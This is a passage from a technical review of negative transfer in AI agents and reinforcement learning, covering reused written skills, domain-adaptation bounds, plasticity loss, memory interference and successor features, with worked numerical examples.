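Even so, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues examined some of the failures and found skills that prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method, displaced an approach that would have worked better, or required a tool the agent couldn't debug. These explanations are plausible, but the losses are small. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest loss, 7.4 percentage points, is a difference of four runs, and several others amount to only one or two.

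On the same benchmark, agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skill. An agent received the task and Anthropic's guide to writing skills, and had to write a skill without solving the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill. Pass rates fell below the no-skill baseline by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

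Much of the loss may have causes other than bad advice in the skills. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the generated skill. In Claude Code, the agent wrote the skill and attempted the task in the same trial, and on at least one task the writing used up the trial before the agent produced an answer. The clearest case of bad advice was a skill that wrongly assumed a 3D scan was in millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. However, ten days after the runs, the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too.

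Self-written skills did better in the grid of 150 pairings. In 25 of them, a model used a skill it had written from its own attempts. Scores rose by an average of 2.4 points across those 25 pairings, though they fell in 5. Those models had already tried similar tasks and had information about which attempts had succeeded, whereas the agents on SkillsBench had to write their skills before solving anything. Skills seem much more useful when a model bases them on its attempts rather than only on prior knowledge.

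### Finding skills in a public collection

Outside a benchmark, an agent is not given the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
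| Curated skills, with an order to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills included | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

With only general public skills to choose from, Claude kept a gain of 3.0 points, while Kimi lost 2.0 and Qwen 0.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models and that stronger ones are better at ignoring them. Claude did open skills less often, in 16% of these runs compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen. But each model had its own harness and found its own skills, so the difference may not come from the models. The harm is also much less well established than the disappearance of the benefit, because each condition had 252 runs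 per model, so Kimi's loss amounts to about five runs and Qwen's to two.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the curated skills nearly give agents the solution. For a task about finding days of flooding, three skills supply the interface for downloading water levels, where to find the flood thresholds, and code for counting the days. Li and colleagues' contributors drew the skills from public repositories or their own experience, and automated checks rejected any that leaked a task's solution. But a skill can pass those checks and still fit a task far better than anything an agent is likely to find by searching.

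Terminal-Bench 2.0, by contrast, has 89 tasks that were not chosen with skills in mind. Skills retrieved from the public collection raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. Claude reached 65.5% when it first attempted each task and then rewrote the retrieved skills for that task. That figure overstates the benefit of the skills, because the no-skill agent had no trial attempt to learn from.

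A skill that matches the task helps more reliably, but it can still do harm. In *EconSkills* (2026), web agents given a skill known to match the task succeeded in 49.3% of 300 paired runs, compared with 41.0% without it. With the skill, 46 runs changed from failure to success and 21 changed from success to failure.

### Moving a skill to another role

A skill that covers the right subject can still do harm if it was tailored to a different purpose. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) built 382 workplace tasks for six professional roles. They had a model revise a skill for handling PDF files, using records of attempts from a single role. The project managers' version improved performance on their own tasks by 11.7 points, and the data scientists' version improved performance on theirs by 6.2. When the researchers swapped the two versions,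 performance fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers use PDFs for executive summaries, while data scientists extract data from them, so advice that suits one role can be wrong for the other.

This result covers one skill and two roles. The losses are presumably relative to the original PDF skill, as in the paper's other revision experiments, so the swapped skills may still have been better than none. The same paper shows more clearly that skills can be worse than no skills, in a simpler test where the model answered in a single call without tools. On infrastructure tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.0% without skills, 48.7% with model-written skills and 43.7% with handcrafted ones.

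*EvoSkill*'s 5.3-point gain on BrowseComp seems to be evidence against this, but its source and target tasks both require long web searches. The method was less successful when Belikova and colleagues ran it on document tasks with Qwen3.5-35B. The skills it developed from narrow experience scored 14.9 points higher than handcrafted skills on the training tasks but 2.7 points lower on new ones. With more varied experience, it lost 3.9 points on new tasks, while another method, Hermes, gained 18.0 under the same conditions. Varied experience can therefore help skills generalise, but the benefit depends on the method.

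### Moving a skill to another model

*Skill Transfer* (2026) reports some of the largest losses from a change of model. A spreadsheet skill designed around GPT-5.4 raised that model's score from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. The paper attributes the drop to the skill's reliance on steps that a strong agent takes without being told. That can't fully explain the results, because the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini improved from 15.5% to 25.5%. GPT-4.1-mini failed most of the tasks without the skill, so there may have been fewer successes for the skill to disrupt.

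In other studies, skills moved between models quite well. For *Work2Skill* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each wrote skills from records of people using computers, and each model then used both sets. All four pairings beat the no-skill baseline on 64 tasks. In *SkillEarth* (2026), on analysing satellite and other earth-observation data, skills from two small Qwen models improved most measures for the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both studies changed the model but kept the type of work the same, and the skills covered specialised procedures that the model using them probably had not learned.

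Some skills appear harmful only because of the baseline they are compared with. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B two skills built by the same method, one by GPT-5.6 Sol and the other by Qwen. On one benchmark of 175 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.1 points lower with the skill from GPT-5.6 Sol than with Qwen's, but 5.4 points higher than with no skill. The stronger model's skill was therefore less useful than Qwen's but not harmful.

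It is harder to say whether skills transfer more safely as code than as text. Several of the most successful SkillsBench skills included working scripts with sensible defaults, but experts had also chosen what those scripts should do. Separating the effect of the code from that of the experts' choices would require testing the same procedure in both forms.

### Results on newer models

The models in the main grid date from early 2026, and SkillsBench covers models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Newer results are mostly for smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna in *Learning by Doing* (2026), a paper on the product Zep Agent Skills. In each of the paper's tests on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of business tasks, skills turned 73 to 94 failures into successes and 14 to 32 successes into failures.

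In its AppWorld results, skills added 5.9 to 22.2 points on tasks whose recorded solutions were used to create them. On other tasks from the same scenarios, the change was between −1.4 and +2.1 points, except for a 9.0-point gain in one GPT-6 Luna test. Results on the source tasks would therefore greatly overstate the benefit for someone whose tasks keep changing.

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna on SkillsBench with skills that the two models had rewritten over 30 rounds without feedback. Whichever model rewrote the skills and whichever used them, scores were lower than with the original skills, by 6.0 points on average. This suggests that a newer model can still spoil a good skill if it never tests its changes, but the comparison doesn't show whether the rewritten skills were worse than using no skill.

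Scores from different editions of SkillsBench are not directly comparable either. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used the current 87 tasks. Only 79 of them appeared in the evaluation of SkillRevise, an earlier method for improving skills, and some of those 79 had since changed.

No published study seems to have compared GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 with and without reused skills yet. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a suitable test that would run leading models with no skill, with a curated skill, and with a library from which they must choose skills themselves. It describes the design and tasks but does not yet report results.

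## Why a skill that worked in one environment fails in another

A skill can work perfectly in its source environment and still do harm in the target environment, because the target may present unfamiliar inputs or familiar inputs that need different answers. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) separates these two causes and proves an upper limit on the target error of a classifier, a model that gives one answer per input. Its example is a spam filter that learns from the email of one group of users and then sorts a new user's email. The result doesn't apply directly to agents, but both causes also affect policies and written skills.

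### The Ben-David bound

For every classifier h in a chosen set,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

Each error is the share of inputs that h gets wrong. The divergence d measures how much source and target inputs differ. Any two classifiers from the set disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. The best joint predictor is the classifier with the lowest sum of source and target error, and λ is that sum.

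To prove this, let h* be the best joint predictor. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

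An engineer can estimate the divergence d without any right answers from the target. Ben-David and colleagues label every source input 0 and every target input 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The better the classifier does, the larger d is. Estimating λ does require right answers from the target, and someone with plenty of those could train on the target instead. Ben-David and colleagues therefore focus on d and expect the right answers to differ little between source and target in practice. That expectation is reasonable for spam, since users mostly agree on what counts as spam, but less reasonable for the PDF skill that Belikova and colleagues moved between project managers and data scientists.

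The bound is an upper limit, so a large value doesn't mean transfer will fail. It also doesn't measure how well a model would do without the source, so it cannot predict negative transfer by itself.

### Matching inputs with different answers

Suppose an agent learns to handle expense claims in office A and then moves to office B, which receives the same mix of claims but has different rules.

| Claim | Share of claims | Office A | Office B |
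|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 25% | Approve | Approve |
| Trains | 25% | Approve | Refer to manager |
| Hotels | 25% | Refer to manager | Approve |
| Taxis | 25% | Refer to manager | Refer to manager |

An agent that has learned office A's rules makes no errors there but gets half the claims wrong in office B. Both offices receive the same claims, so d is zero. Any single classifier has to give one answer for trains and one for hotels, and each answer is wrong in one of the offices, so λ is 25% + 25% = 50%. The bound is then 0 + 0 + 50%, which equals the agent's error in office B. A similarity score based only on the claims would be perfect for these two offices.

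Forcing the source and target inputs to match can make transfer worse. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with numbers as inputs. In the source, the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the right answer is 1 for those above −½ and 0 otherwise. In the target, they are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the right answer is 1 for those below 1½ and 0 otherwise. The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is right in both, so λ is zero.

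Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets range evenly from 0 to 1, so the divergence disappears. But the right answer is now 1 above ½ in the source and 1 below ½ in the target. Whatever a classifier answers for a given number, it is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so its two errors always add up to 100%. A classifier that learned the source perfectly would get every target case wrong. Before the shift, a learner that saw only source data might have settled on "answer 1 above −½", which gets half the target cases wrong, so matching the inputs doubled the error.

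Some popular methods have a similar effect on real data. DANN, the algorithm from the experiment with product photographs, trains a network to produce features that look the same for source and target. Wang, Dai and colleagues point out that a source example can then get the same features as a target example that needs a different answer, so the classifier gives the target example the wrong answer. They trace negative transfer to differences in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues warn about maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure that compares average features without using the answers.

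*A Bayesian Approach to (Online) Transfer Learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2021) models transfer between source and target distributions that may share some parameters. The learner starts with a prior belief about those parameters, and the paper shows that an unsuitable prior leads to negative transfer. For example, when a robot is moved to a new building, an unsuitable prior might treat the floor's friction as shared between the two buildings when only the robot's weight is.

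### Changes of reward, dynamics and observation

The bound assumes that a classifier's answers don't affect its later inputs, but one wrong action can put an agent in states it never encountered in training. It also helps to know whether the target environment rewards different outcomes, responds differently to the same actions, or gives the agent different information about its state.

Take an invented hospital robot that carries samples from a ward to a laboratory. At a junction, one corridor leads through the atrium and takes 2 minutes, while the other goes round the building and takes 6. The robot earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 per minute, so the atrium is worth 8 and the long way 4. The robot may approach the junction from either side, so it has learned to turn towards the atrium sign. It then moves to one of three other hospitals, each with a single difference:

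- In the first, the rewards differ. Managers want a quiet atrium and charge the robot 15 for each crossing.
- In the second, the dynamics differ. The atrium floor is slippery and the robot gets stuck on 80% of crossings. A stuck robot delivers nothing and loses 20 for the 20 minutes it spends waiting for help.
- In the third, the observations differ. The robot's new camera produces a mirror image, so the sign appears on the wrong side.

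On the slippery floor, the expected return through the atrium is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14.4.

| Hospital | Return through atrium | Return by long way | Old policy takes | Loss against best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 8 | 4 | Atrium | 0 |
| Changed reward | −7 | 4 | Atrium | 11 |
| Changed dynamics | −14.4 | 4 | Atrium | 18.4 |
| Changed observation | 8 | 4 | Long way | 4 |

The best action in the source, turning towards the place where the sign appears, is the worst action in all three targets. But in each target, the robot can keep a different part of what it learned. If only the reward changed, it still knows where each corridor leads, and it could work out the new best route as soon as it knew about the charge. If the dynamics changed, that knowledge is out of date, but the robot's goals are the same. With the mirrored camera, flipping the image back makes the old policy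 work again without any training. Flipping wouldn't help if the information were missing. A robot with no camera has to guess which way to turn, and if the atrium is equally often on either side, it averages (8 + 4) / 2 = 6.

The harm also depends on the direction of the move. A robot trained in the hospital with the charge for crossing the atrium would take the long way in the source hospital and lose 4, compared with 11 for the opposite move. But this smaller loss could last longer, because a robot that never enters the atrium won't discover that there is no charge there.

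### Why a trained network can learn more slowly than a new one

An agent that keeps training can eventually correct a bad habit, but it may take longer than an agent with no habit. Let p be the probability that the robot chooses the atrium, and let a single adjustable parameter θ set it through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the atrium is worth R₁ and the long way R₂, the expected return is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂, and its slope with respect to θ is

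p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

Gradient training changes θ in proportion to this slope. In the hospital with the charge, R₁ − R₂ is −11 for any robot. A new robot starts at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. A robot that already chooses the atrium 99.9% of the time has p(1 − p) ≈ 0.001, so its first updates are on average about 250 times smaller. It also tries the better route only once in a thousand trips.

Real networks have many more parameters, but they can fail just as badly. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) studied Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, using the algorithms SAC and PPO. With 3 million training steps, new networks learned to push an object past a wall and to close a window, with success rates near 100%. The study then trained networks on three tasks in a row. After learning to sweep an object into a hole, the networks completely failed to learn the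 wall task with either algorithm. Every weight was free to change, so the failure didn't come from a constraint protecting the old task.

A possible explanation is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn anything new. Researchers have linked it to several changes inside networks. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every input, the unit receives no gradient and goes dormant, so training stops changing it. The network's features can also collapse, so that different inputs produce nearly the same internal values. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) identifies a third change as a central mechanism, in which most eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, are near zero when a new task begins. These eigenvalues measure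 how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so the loss then has little curvature in most directions.

Ahn and colleagues' networks showed mixed signs of lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning. On the wall task, many units were dormant and the features had partly collapsed, but the rank of the Hessian stayed high and the weights were still changing a lot. Four existing remedies for lost plasticity left success on this task far below that of a new network. Yet the network that had struggled with the wall task learned its third task, closing a window, much more successfully, even though it had trained for longer by then. If it had simply lost the ability to learn, it should have done badly on the third task too.

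A further experiment suggests that the content of the earlier learning caused the harm. Ahn and colleagues gave the agent a new network for the wall task and fed that network features from a second one that stored the earlier task. The agent still struggled, whereas a new network without those features learned the task. A new network has not yet lost any plasticity, so the old features seem to have been enough to cause the failure.

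Ahn and colleagues tested how common the problem was in 780 experiments on pairs of tasks, covering 39 pairs of task groups with ten random seeds and two algorithms, SAC and PPO. Harm depended on the tasks and their order. With SAC, pushing tasks did little harm to later tasks but were harmed when they came second, while sweeping tasks both caused harm and were harmed. PPO generally did worse than SAC. One reason may be that SAC rewards an agent for varying its actions, which would prevent a probability as extreme as the robot's 99.9%, but they did not test this.

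They also trained agents on longer sequences, with the following average changes in success rate compared with learning each task from scratch.

| Sequence | SAC, same network | PPO, same network | SAC, reset network | PPO, reset network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −9.6 | −37.9 | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| Random | −19.3 | −42.5 | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| Hard | −50.0 | −62.4 | −4.1 | +2.5 |

The random sequence is the best guide to ordinary use, because Ahn and colleagues chose the easy sequence for having very little negative transfer and the hard one for having a great deal. The paired experiments could hardly have shown a benefit from earlier training, because they used only tasks that a new network learns almost perfectly. That left little room to raise final success, and the experiments did not count gains in learning speed.

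The reset columns show the remedy the paper proposes. The agent starts each task with a new network, then a second network learns to copy the result while rehearsing stored examples from earlier tasks. This keeps forgetting to 5 points or less. Resetting prevents negative transfer but also rules out positive transfer, so every new task requires a full training run. Protecting old skills without resetting doesn't solve the problem. With ClonEx, for example, the agent forgot almost nothing on the hard sequence but still learned its tasks 51.3 points worse than from scratch with SAC. The published version of the study, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds that methods for increasing positive transfer did not fix negative transfer either.

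### Lost plasticity in language models

Networks can also lose plasticity more generally, although this may take a very long time. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained small language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's prediction error fell. They then discarded the copy, so the model itself never learned Vietnamese.

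All eight models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the embedding table), eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle, while the 83-million model began to decline only after the seventh. The larger models improved first, and the largest reduced its area under the error curve by more than 1.5%. The number of cycles before decline grew more slowly than model size, so making models larger delays the problem but probably doesn't remove it. The researchers reset the optimiser, which holds running averages from earlier training, before each language, so the decline must come from the weights. They looked at dormant units, growing weights and inactive parts of the attention mechanism but found no single cause.

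These results do not establish negative transfer, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare each model with itself after the first cycle. A test for negative transfer would compare each model with a new network that learns only Vietnamese. A model could have lost some plasticity and still learn Vietnamese faster than a new network, because it already knows eight other languages.

The models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of languages, so the loss does not require sudden changes of task, though such changes may make it worse. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) criticises earlier research for assuming abrupt changes and proposes reducing the loss by blending one task into the next, either by interpolating between them or by sampling from both. It also distinguishes a network that can no longer fit new training data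 from one that fits the data but does badly on new cases. An engineer who looks only at training error would miss the second problem.

### Written skills that leave out a step

Agents that store experience as text avoid lost plasticity because their weights stay fixed, but they can still reuse a solution from one task on another that only looks similar. Hu and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld with two kinds of instruction, "put X in Y" and "put a clean X in Y". The instructions share most of their words, but the second requires the agent to wash the object first.

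The agent, which ran on the language model Qwen-Plus, attempted 200 cases of one task and then 200 of the other. It stored every attempt, successful or not. Before each case, it retrieved the stored entry that best matched that case according to BM25, a formula that scores shared words. In one condition, the agent stored raw records with every observation and action. In the other, the language model reduced each attempt to about three general insights, such as which places to search first. Hu and colleagues then tested the agent on 100 new cases and averaged two runs.

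| Target task and type of memory | No memory | Memories of target task only | Other task learned first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put a clean X in Y", raw records | 54.0% | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| "Put a clean X in Y", insights | 54.0% | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| "Put X in Y", raw records | 95.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | −0.5 |
| "Put X in Y", insights | 95.0% | 97.0% | 94.5% | −2.5 |

Adding raw records from the simpler task lowered success on the cleaning task from 80.5% to 71.0%, while adding insights from it raised success from 65.5% to 72.0%. Hu and colleagues conclude that abstract memories are safer to reuse, but on this pair of tasks the two conditions ended only 1 point apart. The two changes differ by 16 points, and 15 of those come from the starting levels. Raw records were much more useful than insights when they all came from the cleaning task, so success had further to fall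 when other records were added.

Both results are well above the 54% the agent achieved without memory. An operator who can only switch the memory on or off should therefore leave it on, and one who can also control its contents could do better by keeping out the simpler task's raw records. With 200 test attempts per condition, the standard error of each change is between 4 and 5 points, so the loss from raw records is fairly convincing and the gain from insights is less so. The standard error also doesn't include the variation between memories built in different runs.

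Adding the simpler task's raw records lowered success by 26.1 points on the 46 cases that the agent had failed without memory, and raised it by 4.6 points on the 54 it had solved. Since the agent had failed all 46 cases without memory, the records took away help that other memories had provided. The agent's success rate dropped soon after it switched to the cleaning task and was still lower at the end of the 200 cases.

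In one failure, an agent was told to put a clean bowl in the fridge and retrieved a successful record of putting a bowl away without washing it. It found a bowl on the dining table, wrote that "it's reasonable to assume it's clean", and put it straight in the fridge. An agent with memories of only the cleaning task washed the bowl first, as did the agent with insights from both tasks. As with the two offices, the old case closely matched the new one in wording but called for a different action.

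In a second failure, an agent with raw records put a towel in a sink and looked for soap but never used the cleaning command. An agent with insights succeeded after retrieving the advice that this command works only once the agent reaches a cleaning station. That advice can only have come from an earlier cleaning task, so the agent may have succeeded more because it retrieved the right memory than because the memory was written in abstract form.

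In the reverse direction, performance with raw records fell by only 0.5 points, probably because a record that includes washing still solves the simpler task with one unnecessary step. A similarity score that is the same in both directions cannot represent this difference. Performance with insights fell by 2.5 points in the reverse direction, so abstraction was not always safer.

BabyAI provides better evidence for insights. When the agent had to find an object after learning a more varied task, it ended at 46.0% with raw records and 55.0% with insights, compared with 49% without memory. The 3-point drop with raw records is well within chance. When the tasks were reversed, both types of memory added about 7 points.

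How the agent stored its insights also mattered. On the cleaning task, Hu and colleagues compared keeping each attempt's insights together, storing each insight separately, and storing them separately but retrieving again every four steps.

| Storage of insights | Memories of cleaning task only | Simpler task learned first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| Separate | 55.0% | 53.0% | −2.0 |
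| Separate, with repeated retrieval | 79.5% | 78.0% | −1.5 |

Choosing by the change alone would mean storing the insights together and ending at 72.0%, although repeated retrieval reaches 78.0%. Separate storage did badly here, probably because cleaning and placing form one procedure and the agent retrieved only fragments of it.

Separate storage failed in BabyAI for another reason. Memories of searching for objects and their instructions were nearly all alike, and 240 retrievals returned only 13 different entries. When those entries were added to the memory after the more varied task, they crowded out the older ones, and success on the earlier task fell by 10 points. The same arrangement had also produced the 15-point forward transfer described earlier, so someone who measured only forward transfer would have missed this drop.

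The study covers one pair of tasks in each of two simulated environments, with one language model and one retrieval formula, BM25. BM25 matches words, and a retriever that recognised "clean" as a separate requirement might have avoided the bowl error.

### Finding the cause

These causes need different remedies, so once a paired test has confirmed the harm, it helps to find out which one is responsible. For a policy, the evaluator can start by replaying recorded source actions in the target from the same starting state, without letting the policy choose. Any difference in the resulting states or rewards must then come from the environment. If the dynamics are partly random, each action needs several repeats. The evaluator also has to measure the state independently, for instance with an overhead camera, because a faulty sensor on the robot can make unchanged dynamics look different.

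The key test for a skill stored in network weights is to compare the reused network with a new one on several targets. For a written skill, it is to rerun the agent with the text edited or replaced. A failure can have more than one cause, so if a remedy recovers only part of the loss, more tests are needed.

| Cause | Sign | Test that tells it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reward | The same actions lead to the same states but earn less | Replay source actions and compare states and rewards separately: only the rewards differ |
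| Changed dynamics | The same actions lead to different states | Replay source actions and measure the states independently: the states differ |
| Changed observation | Replayed actions still work, but the policy now chooses different ones | Give the policy the true state in the source's format: performance recovers |
| Lost plasticity | The network learns every new task slowly, and more slowly the longer it has trained | Train copies on several unrelated tasks alongside new networks: the copies are slower on all of them |
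| Interference from an earlier task | The network learns some targets slowly and others normally | Change the earlier task but not the amount of training: the slow targets change |
| Missing step in a written skill | The agent follows the skill and repeatedly fails the same requirement | Add the step to the skill: success recovers |
| Useful skill crowded out | The library contains a suitable skill, but the agent retrieves another | Put the suitable skill in the context by hand: success recovers |

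## Choosing a source by comparing features of the environments

The tests in the previous section are used to explain harm that has already happened. An agent with several stored skills can avoid some of that harm by comparing each source with the target before reusing anything. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides similarity measures into model-based ones, which compare the environments, and performance-based ones, which compare what agents learned in them or how much reuse helped.

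### What an agent can compare before reuse

The hospital robot from the previous section shows why comparing environments matters. It learned to turn towards the atrium sign, which was wrong in three other hospitals. The table compares each of those hospitals with the source hospital.

| Comparison | Charge for crossing | Slippery floor | Mirrored camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Same | Same | Nearly the same |
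| Dynamics | Same | Different | Same |
| Rewards | Different | Same | Same |
| Best turn for a given image | Opposite | Opposite | Opposite |
| Description ("carry samples to the laboratory") | Same | Same | Same |

Comparing observations requires only images or sensor readings from both environments. It misses the charge, and it misses the slippery floor unless the floor looks wet. It can even miss the mirrored camera. If the robot approaches the junction equally often from each side, the sign appears on the left half the time in both hospitals, and only details such as reversed lettering differ.

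Comparing dynamics requires records of states, actions and next states. Visús and colleagues describe one method that trains a model on records from one environment to predict the next state, then measures its average error on records from the other. The result depends on the units, since an error of one metre counts a hundred times as much if the records use centimetres. It also depends on where the agent has been, because a robot that has never entered the new atrium has no records of its floor.

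A simple way to compare rewards is to take the mean squared difference over all pairs of states and actions. Suppose there are 100 pairs and the reward for one of them falls by 15. The mean squared difference is 15²/100 = 2.25, even if the old policy takes that action in every episode. Adding 2 to the reward for every action gives a larger difference, 4, but doesn't change which policy is best in a task of fixed length.

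Comparing good policies is the only method in the table that detects all three changes. But it requires a good policy for the target, and an agent that has one no longer needs to reuse anything. Comparing policies after partial training gives an earlier but rougher answer. Some measures compare the weights of the policies' networks instead of their actions, but networks with different weights can behave identically.

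Text descriptions are very easy to compare, but they leave out whatever the writer didn't think to mention. Here, a sentence about the charge or the floor would have been more useful than thousands of images.

These measures all rank sources, so one always comes first, but Visús and colleagues knew of no theoretical guarantee that the most similar source is similar enough to help.

### Successor features

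When only the rewards change, an agent can do better than a general similarity score, because it can calculate how well each stored policy would do on the new task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, do this by writing the reward for each step as a weighted sum of features:

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The features φ describe what happened in the step, such as a delivery or a breakage. The weights w specify how much the current task rewards or penalises each feature, so a new task in the same environment differs only in its weights.

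For each stored policy, the agent keeps the feature totals it can expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ(step 1) + γφ(step 2) + γ²φ(step 3) + …

These totals are the successor features. The agent can learn them with ordinary reinforcement-learning methods by putting features in the place of rewards. Since the weights are the same at every step, they factor out of the sum, and the expected return is

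Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose a delivery robot has a fast policy and a careful one, and its features are parcels delivered and damage.

| Policy | Parcels delivered | Damage | Return under weights (1, 0) | Return under weights (1, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 | 10 | −5 |
| Careful | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If there is no penalty for damage, the fast policy is better. If the penalty is 5 per unit of damage, the fast policy's return is 10 − 15 = −5 and the careful policy is better. The two policies have equal returns when the penalty is 1 per unit. A robot that had stored only the fast policy's old return of 10 could not have predicted these results.

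The robot still needs the new weights. Someone can supply them, as with a price list, or the robot can estimate them from the rewards it receives. Estimating them is much easier than learning a policy. With two features and no noise, two steps with different mixtures of features are enough to determine both weights.

#### Combining stored policies

The robot doesn't have to choose one policy for the whole task. Generalized policy improvement selects, in each state, the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

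π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

Barreto and colleagues prove that if the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the resulting policy's value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy.

It can also beat all of them. Suppose the robot spends half its shift in a yard and half in a warehouse, and chooses a speed for each place. The pairs below give parcels and damage, and add up to the totals above.

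| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Yard | (6, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Warehouse | (4, 2) | (3, 0) |

A new depot subtracts 1.5 from the reward for each unit of damage, so the weights are (1, −1.5). Without discounting, the fast policy returns 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and the careful one returns 7. The careful policy's successor features also cover the case where the robot goes fast in the yard and then follows the careful policy. That gives (6, 1) + (3, 0) = (9, 1), which is worth 7.5, the highest stored value for the yard. In the warehouse, going slowly is worth 3 and going fast is worth 1. The robot therefore drives fast in the yard and slowly in the warehouse, which neither stored policy does, and gets a return of 7.5.

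#### The bound from the distance between weights

Barreto and colleagues also limit how far this combined policy can fall below the best possible policy for the new task. If each stored policy was optimal for its own weights wⱼ, then

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × minⱼ |w − wⱼ| + ε)

Here |w − wⱼ| is the distance between the new task's weights and those of a stored task, and φₘₐₓ is the greatest magnitude the feature list can have in one step. An agent that has already solved a task with nearly the same weights is therefore guaranteed to do well on the new one.

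The guarantee is weak unless the stored weights are very close to the new ones. Suppose γ is 0.95, φₘₐₓ is 1, and the stored values are exact. If the nearest stored weights are 1.5 away, the bound is 40 × 1.5 = 60. But a discounted total of deliveries or damage cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so under weights (1, −1.5) every policy returns between −30 and 20. No loss can exceed 50, so the bound of 60 adds no information. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require stored weights within 0.025 of the new ones. Barreto and colleagues suggest building a library that covers the relevant range of weights. With only two weights, each between −1 and 1, covering the range this finely would take more than 2,000 policies.

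The distance is also a poor way to pick a single policy. Suppose the robot learned the fast policy under weights (1, 0) and the careful one under (1, −5). The new weights (1, −1.5) are 1.5 away from the fast policy's weights and 3.5 away from the careful policy's, but the careful policy gets a higher return, 7 against 5.5. Doubling every weight changes the distance but not the best policy. An agent that has successor features should choose by their dot product with the new weights, which predicts the return.

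A predicted return is also easier to use than a similarity score because an engineer can compare it with an estimate of the no-skill baseline. The theorems relate the combined policy to the stored policies and to the best possible one, but not to this baseline, so an agent whose stored policies all suit the target badly may still do worse than one that trains from scratch.

#### Why the dynamics must match

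Suppose the hospital robot stores the total deliveries, minutes and atrium crossings for each route. The totals are (1, 2, 1) for the atrium and (1, 6, 0) for the long way. The source weights are (10, −1, 0), which give returns of 8 and 4. In the hospital that penalizes crossings, the weights become (10, −1, −15) and the returns become −7 and 4, so the robot switches to the long way without further training. The stored totals are correct only while actions have the same consequences as before.

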